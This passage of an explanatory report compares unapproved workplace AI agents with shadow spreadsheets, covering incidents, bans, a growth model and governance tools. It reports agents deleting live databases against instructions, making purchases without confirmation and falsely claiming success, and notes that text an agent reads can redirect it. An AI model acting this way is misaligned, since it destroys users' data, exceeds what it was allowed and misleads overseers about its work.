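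| PocketOS | A software company, though PocketOS gave it the task | The live database | A token the founder had created | The founder noticed within minutes | Customers had no record of recent bookings until the host recovered the data | No, the company had chosen the tool |

The two spreadsheets caused harm because people trusted their output and acted on it. At PocketOS the agent did the damage directly, so nobody had time to stop it, but the damage was obvious. JPMorgan's error, by contrast, went unnoticed for months. Agents can also fail without anyone noticing, as the budget agent does.

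These cases can't show how often anything happens, but they can show whether patterns from the older history have started to appear with agents.

### Inventories will be incomplete: already true

Banks missed some files when they searched for spreadsheets, and companies are missing some agents too. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, most security professionals had come across an agent they hadn't known about.

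Even people who specialise in finding agents fall behind new ones. OpenClaw appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed their detector's catalogue, so the detector could recognise it only by general signs, such as contact with a model service. Canale and Soulis also cite a report by the security company Snyk that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI. Snyk studied customers of its own discovery product, and its "AI footprint" includes more than agents, so the exact share is not a reliable measure for agents in general.

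Lists of agents made with low-code tools are more complete, so the gaps are mostly in scripts, private accounts and outside services.

### Useful agents will outlive their builders: likely, but early

Companies in the study of 27 shadow systems seldom dropped one that many people used. Such systems can also last for reasons other than usefulness. In *Shadow systems, risk, and shifting power relations in organizations*, Furstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2017) explain why a savings bank's shadow systems lasted partly by shifts of power between business departments and central IT.

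Microsoft has built a way to find and reassign agents whose builders have left, which suggests that its customers already have such agents. But most employees' agents are too new for anyone to know whether they will last a decade, as some spreadsheets have.

Unlike a spreadsheet, an abandoned agent can also stop working because a provider retires its model. Providers retire versions of their hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems. If the clerk's script names a particular version, it will stop working when the provider withdraws that version, unless somebody edits the script. An agent in Copilot Studio can last longer because Microsoft moves it to a newer model automatically. Home-made scripts may therefore stop working sooner than spreadsheets did, while agents on large platforms keep running with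 nobody maintaining them.

### Errors will persist after approval: true of products, untested for individual agents

JPMorgan's reviewers identified weaknesses in the risk model, approved it and never checked whether anyone had corrected them. Approved AI products have also gone wrong in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three that had seemed capable in internal assessments. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and New York City's official chatbot advised businesses to do things that were illegal.

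None of these closely matches the JPMorgan case, where reviewers examined a specific model for a specific use. A close match would be an employee's agent that passed an individual review and then made the same mistake for months. No such case seems to be public, perhaps because few companies have reviewed agents individually for long enough.

### Bans will move some use out of sight: plausible, but unmeasured

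When Bank of America's computing budget didn't cover personal computers, employees claimed them as office supplies. Canale and Soulis expect something similar with agents, and argue that blocking agents pushes employees towards personal devices and other places the company can't see. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers, some of whom already worried about this.

Nobody has measured how much use moves elsewhere after a ban, partly because security teams can't always tell whether employees have stopped or switched to their home computers.

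A ban can still be worthwhile if some employees hide their agents instead of giving them up. If 100 employees each use an unapproved agent and a ban persuades 80 to stop, the company has far fewer agents to worry about, although the remaining 20 are harder to find. Whether the company is better off depends on what those 20 agents can access.

### Firm rules will follow large losses: true within companies, untested for governments

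Official scrutiny and new rules tend to follow failures. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron and WorldCom. JPMorgan's trading losses prompted the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, which examined what the losses meant for the Volcker Rule, a limit on banks' trading for their own profit that regulators were still drafting. The guidance on financial models was an exception, because American regulators issued it nine months before JPMorgan approved its faulty model.

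Companies have already followed the pattern of tightening controls after an incident with agents. Vercel made new environment variables sensitive by default the day after it announced its breach, and Railway delayed deletions through its API after the PocketOS incident. Governments have mostly issued voluntary advice, and no publicly reported loss from a shadow agent comes close to JPMorgan's. The EU's AI Act is an exception, because the EU adopted it before employees' agents were common. A very large loss would probably bring stricter rules elsewhere, but that prediction is based only on the history of spreadsheets.

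### Where the comparison fails

A wrong number in a spreadsheet usually has no effect until a person acts on it, and that person may notice it looks odd. **An agent can act without anyone checking the result.** This is partly a difference of degree, because Public Health England's process also passed on results unchecked. But that process could only follow the steps its designers had written, whereas PocketOS's agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to touch.

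**An agent can also do the same job differently each time.** JPMorgan's formula made the same error every time it ran, so anyone who worked through a single row by hand could have found it. Checking a single run of an agent may not reveal the errors it makes in other runs.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on five models, giving each the same 50 professional tasks five times. With the set-up unchanged, between 18% and 46% of the tasks, depending on the model, varied between pass, partial credit and failure. In a larger series of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A reviewer who tested the agent once on any of the other 12 might have seen it pass and approved it.

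These were long, difficult tasks, and an agent that reminds managers about invoices should be more consistent. The measurements were also unstable, as Sonnet's results changed on 25% of the 87 tasks in one series but on 46% of a 50-task subset in another. Still, better models haven't removed the problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. On a second benchmark used by Sediqin and colleagues, which included models from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 didn't consistently repeat 21 of its 43 passes over five runs.

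**The supplier can change an agent's model.** A new version of Excel rarely changes what an old formula does. On 30 May 2026, Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio agents from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft warned in a notice, reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that responses might vary in tone, formatting or quality. Administrators could postpone the move once, for 30 days, which gave them time to test their agents. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can also change a hosted model without changing its version or address, so a builder may see no sign of the change.

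Relying on a supplier also exposes unrelated companies to the same failure, whereas JPMorgan's wrong formula was a problem for JPMorgan alone. Vercel said that the compromise of Context.ai's application might affect hundreds of users across many organisations, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*.

**Text that an agent reads can change what the agent does.** A spreadsheet only stores an instruction typed into a cell, but an agent that reads the instruction may follow it. Spreadsheets can carry malicious macros, but a company can block macros and still read the text. The reminder agent has to read the invoices, so a new email can make it dangerous even if its builder has changed nothing since the review.

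**Agents can create more software.** A clerk who asks a coding agent to tidy up the invoice process might end up with three scripts, a scheduled task and an MCP server, and know about only one. If one of the scripts calls a model, that script may create more software.

### A model of how shadow agents could multiply

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show what this could do to the amount of shadow IT. They start with the older kind, in which employees acquire tools that somebody else has made:

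S(t+1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + κ × A(t)

Each month the organisation retires some tools and gains new ones. Once everyone who will use such tools has started, the number of tools levels off when additions equal retirements. If all N employees use them, that number is κN/δ.

With agents, the equation becomes:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
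| S(t) | Unapproved tools in month t, without agents | |
| X(t) | Unapproved artifacts in month t, including scripts, automations and MCP servers | |
| A(t) | Employees using unapproved tools or agents in month t | Rises towards all N employees |
| κ (kappa) | Tools that each user acquires per month, without agents | 0.05 (implied) |
| ρ (rho) | Artifacts that each agent user creates per month | 0.5 |
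| δ (delta) | Share of the stock retired per month, through removal or neglect | 0.05, then 0.15 |
| φ (phi) | Share of artifacts that are agentic and can create others | |
| σ (sigma) | New artifacts that each agentic one creates per month without a person | |
| σφ | Reproduction rate of the whole stock | 0.10 (implied) |

A reproduction rate of 0.10 could mean that one artifact in five is agentic and each of these creates a new artifact every two months (0.2 × 0.5).

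If the organisation retires 5% of artifacts a month while 10% reproduce, the stock grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months, even if employees make no new ones themselves. The stock grows without limit whenever the reproduction rate, σφ, is larger than the retirement rate, δ.

Raising retirement to 15% reverses this. Each month, the existing stock shrinks by 5% and each employee adds half an artifact, so the total settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artifacts per employee, ten times the classic level. Canale and Soulis conclude that besides retiring artifacts, organisations need to slow the creation of new ones, for instance by offering approved alternatives and limiting what agents can access.

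Retiring that many would be hard. Suppose the original 5% is all due to neglect, and the security team can see only a third of the artifacts, as in Snyk's estimate. To remove another 10% of the total each month, the team would have to remove 30% of the artifacts it can see.

**Nobody has measured σ**, the rate at which agentic artifacts create others on their own. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and don't claim that any organisation has reached the point of unlimited growth. They cite a study in which tools that change something, rather than just look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use in little more than a year. This shows that agents are acting more, but not that their creations reproduce. Whether the stock of artifacts grows without limit depends on σ. With 5% retirement, a σ of 6% gives unlimited growth, while a σ of 4% gives a stock that eventually levels off at 50 per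 employee.

The model is also linear, so twice as many artifacts always produce twice as many new ones. If every employee used an agent from the first month, the fast-growing version would give each of them about 177 artifacts after five years and nearly 3,500 after ten. Long before that, employees would run out of tasks worth automating, and someone would question the cost of the AI models. The growth model also counts a script that renames photographs the same as an agent that pays suppliers, so a tenfold rise in artifacts needn't mean a tenfold rise in risk.

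The tenfold rise is the more believable part because it doesn't require reproduction. With σ at zero and retirement at 5%, the stock still settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 per employee. The increase comes entirely from the assumption that people with agents make tools ten times as fast as they used to acquire them. That figure is also invented, but building small tools has clearly become much easier. Companies should probably prepare for many more home-made tools and treat runaway growth as a possibility to watch for.

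### Ways in which agents are easier to govern

JPMorgan's task force couldn't establish when the wrong formula had entered the spreadsheet. An agent can leave a much better record, because the software that runs it can save every request from the model and every result.

Sediqin and colleagues used such records to compare each agent's closing message with its saved work. They confirmed false claims of success on 17 to 55 of 97 tasks, depending on the model. A manager who read only the closing messages would have missed these failures. On a second benchmark, their checks rejected 104 of 180 recorded passes. Fixed rules that re-marked the work and compared repeated runs were enough to reject 90 of those, without human or AI judgement.

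The researchers had a marking program for every task, which most companies lack. One would be easy to write for the clerk's agent, since each reminder should go to the approver named in the spreadsheet. But a home-made script keeps a log to check only if its builder thought to include one.

Most agents depend on a central model service, which gives employers a means of control they never had over spreadsheets. A bank couldn't switch off a copy of a spreadsheet that somebody had saved elsewhere. If staff get their model keys from the company, the IT department can see which keys are in use and cancel any of them.

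An organisation can also make the keys it issues expire, which retires forgotten agents without anyone having to find them. If keys last six months and owners let half of them lapse, about 8% of the agents that use them will stop each month. Expiry doesn't stop agents whose owners pay for their own key or run a downloaded model.

Reviews can also be partly automatic. Microsoft says builders in Copilot Studio can run a set of test questions before and after they publish an agent, and its *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists tests that cover whole conversations. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic checks that block a model update until the agent passes. A company could repeat such tests on hundreds of agents overnight, whereas an independent check of one complicated spreadsheet can take days.

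The tests can only reveal problems that their questions cover, though. Builders can write the questions themselves or have AI generate them, and a finance employee who has forgotten about the salary sheet is unlikely to ask the agent what the deputy head of sales earns.
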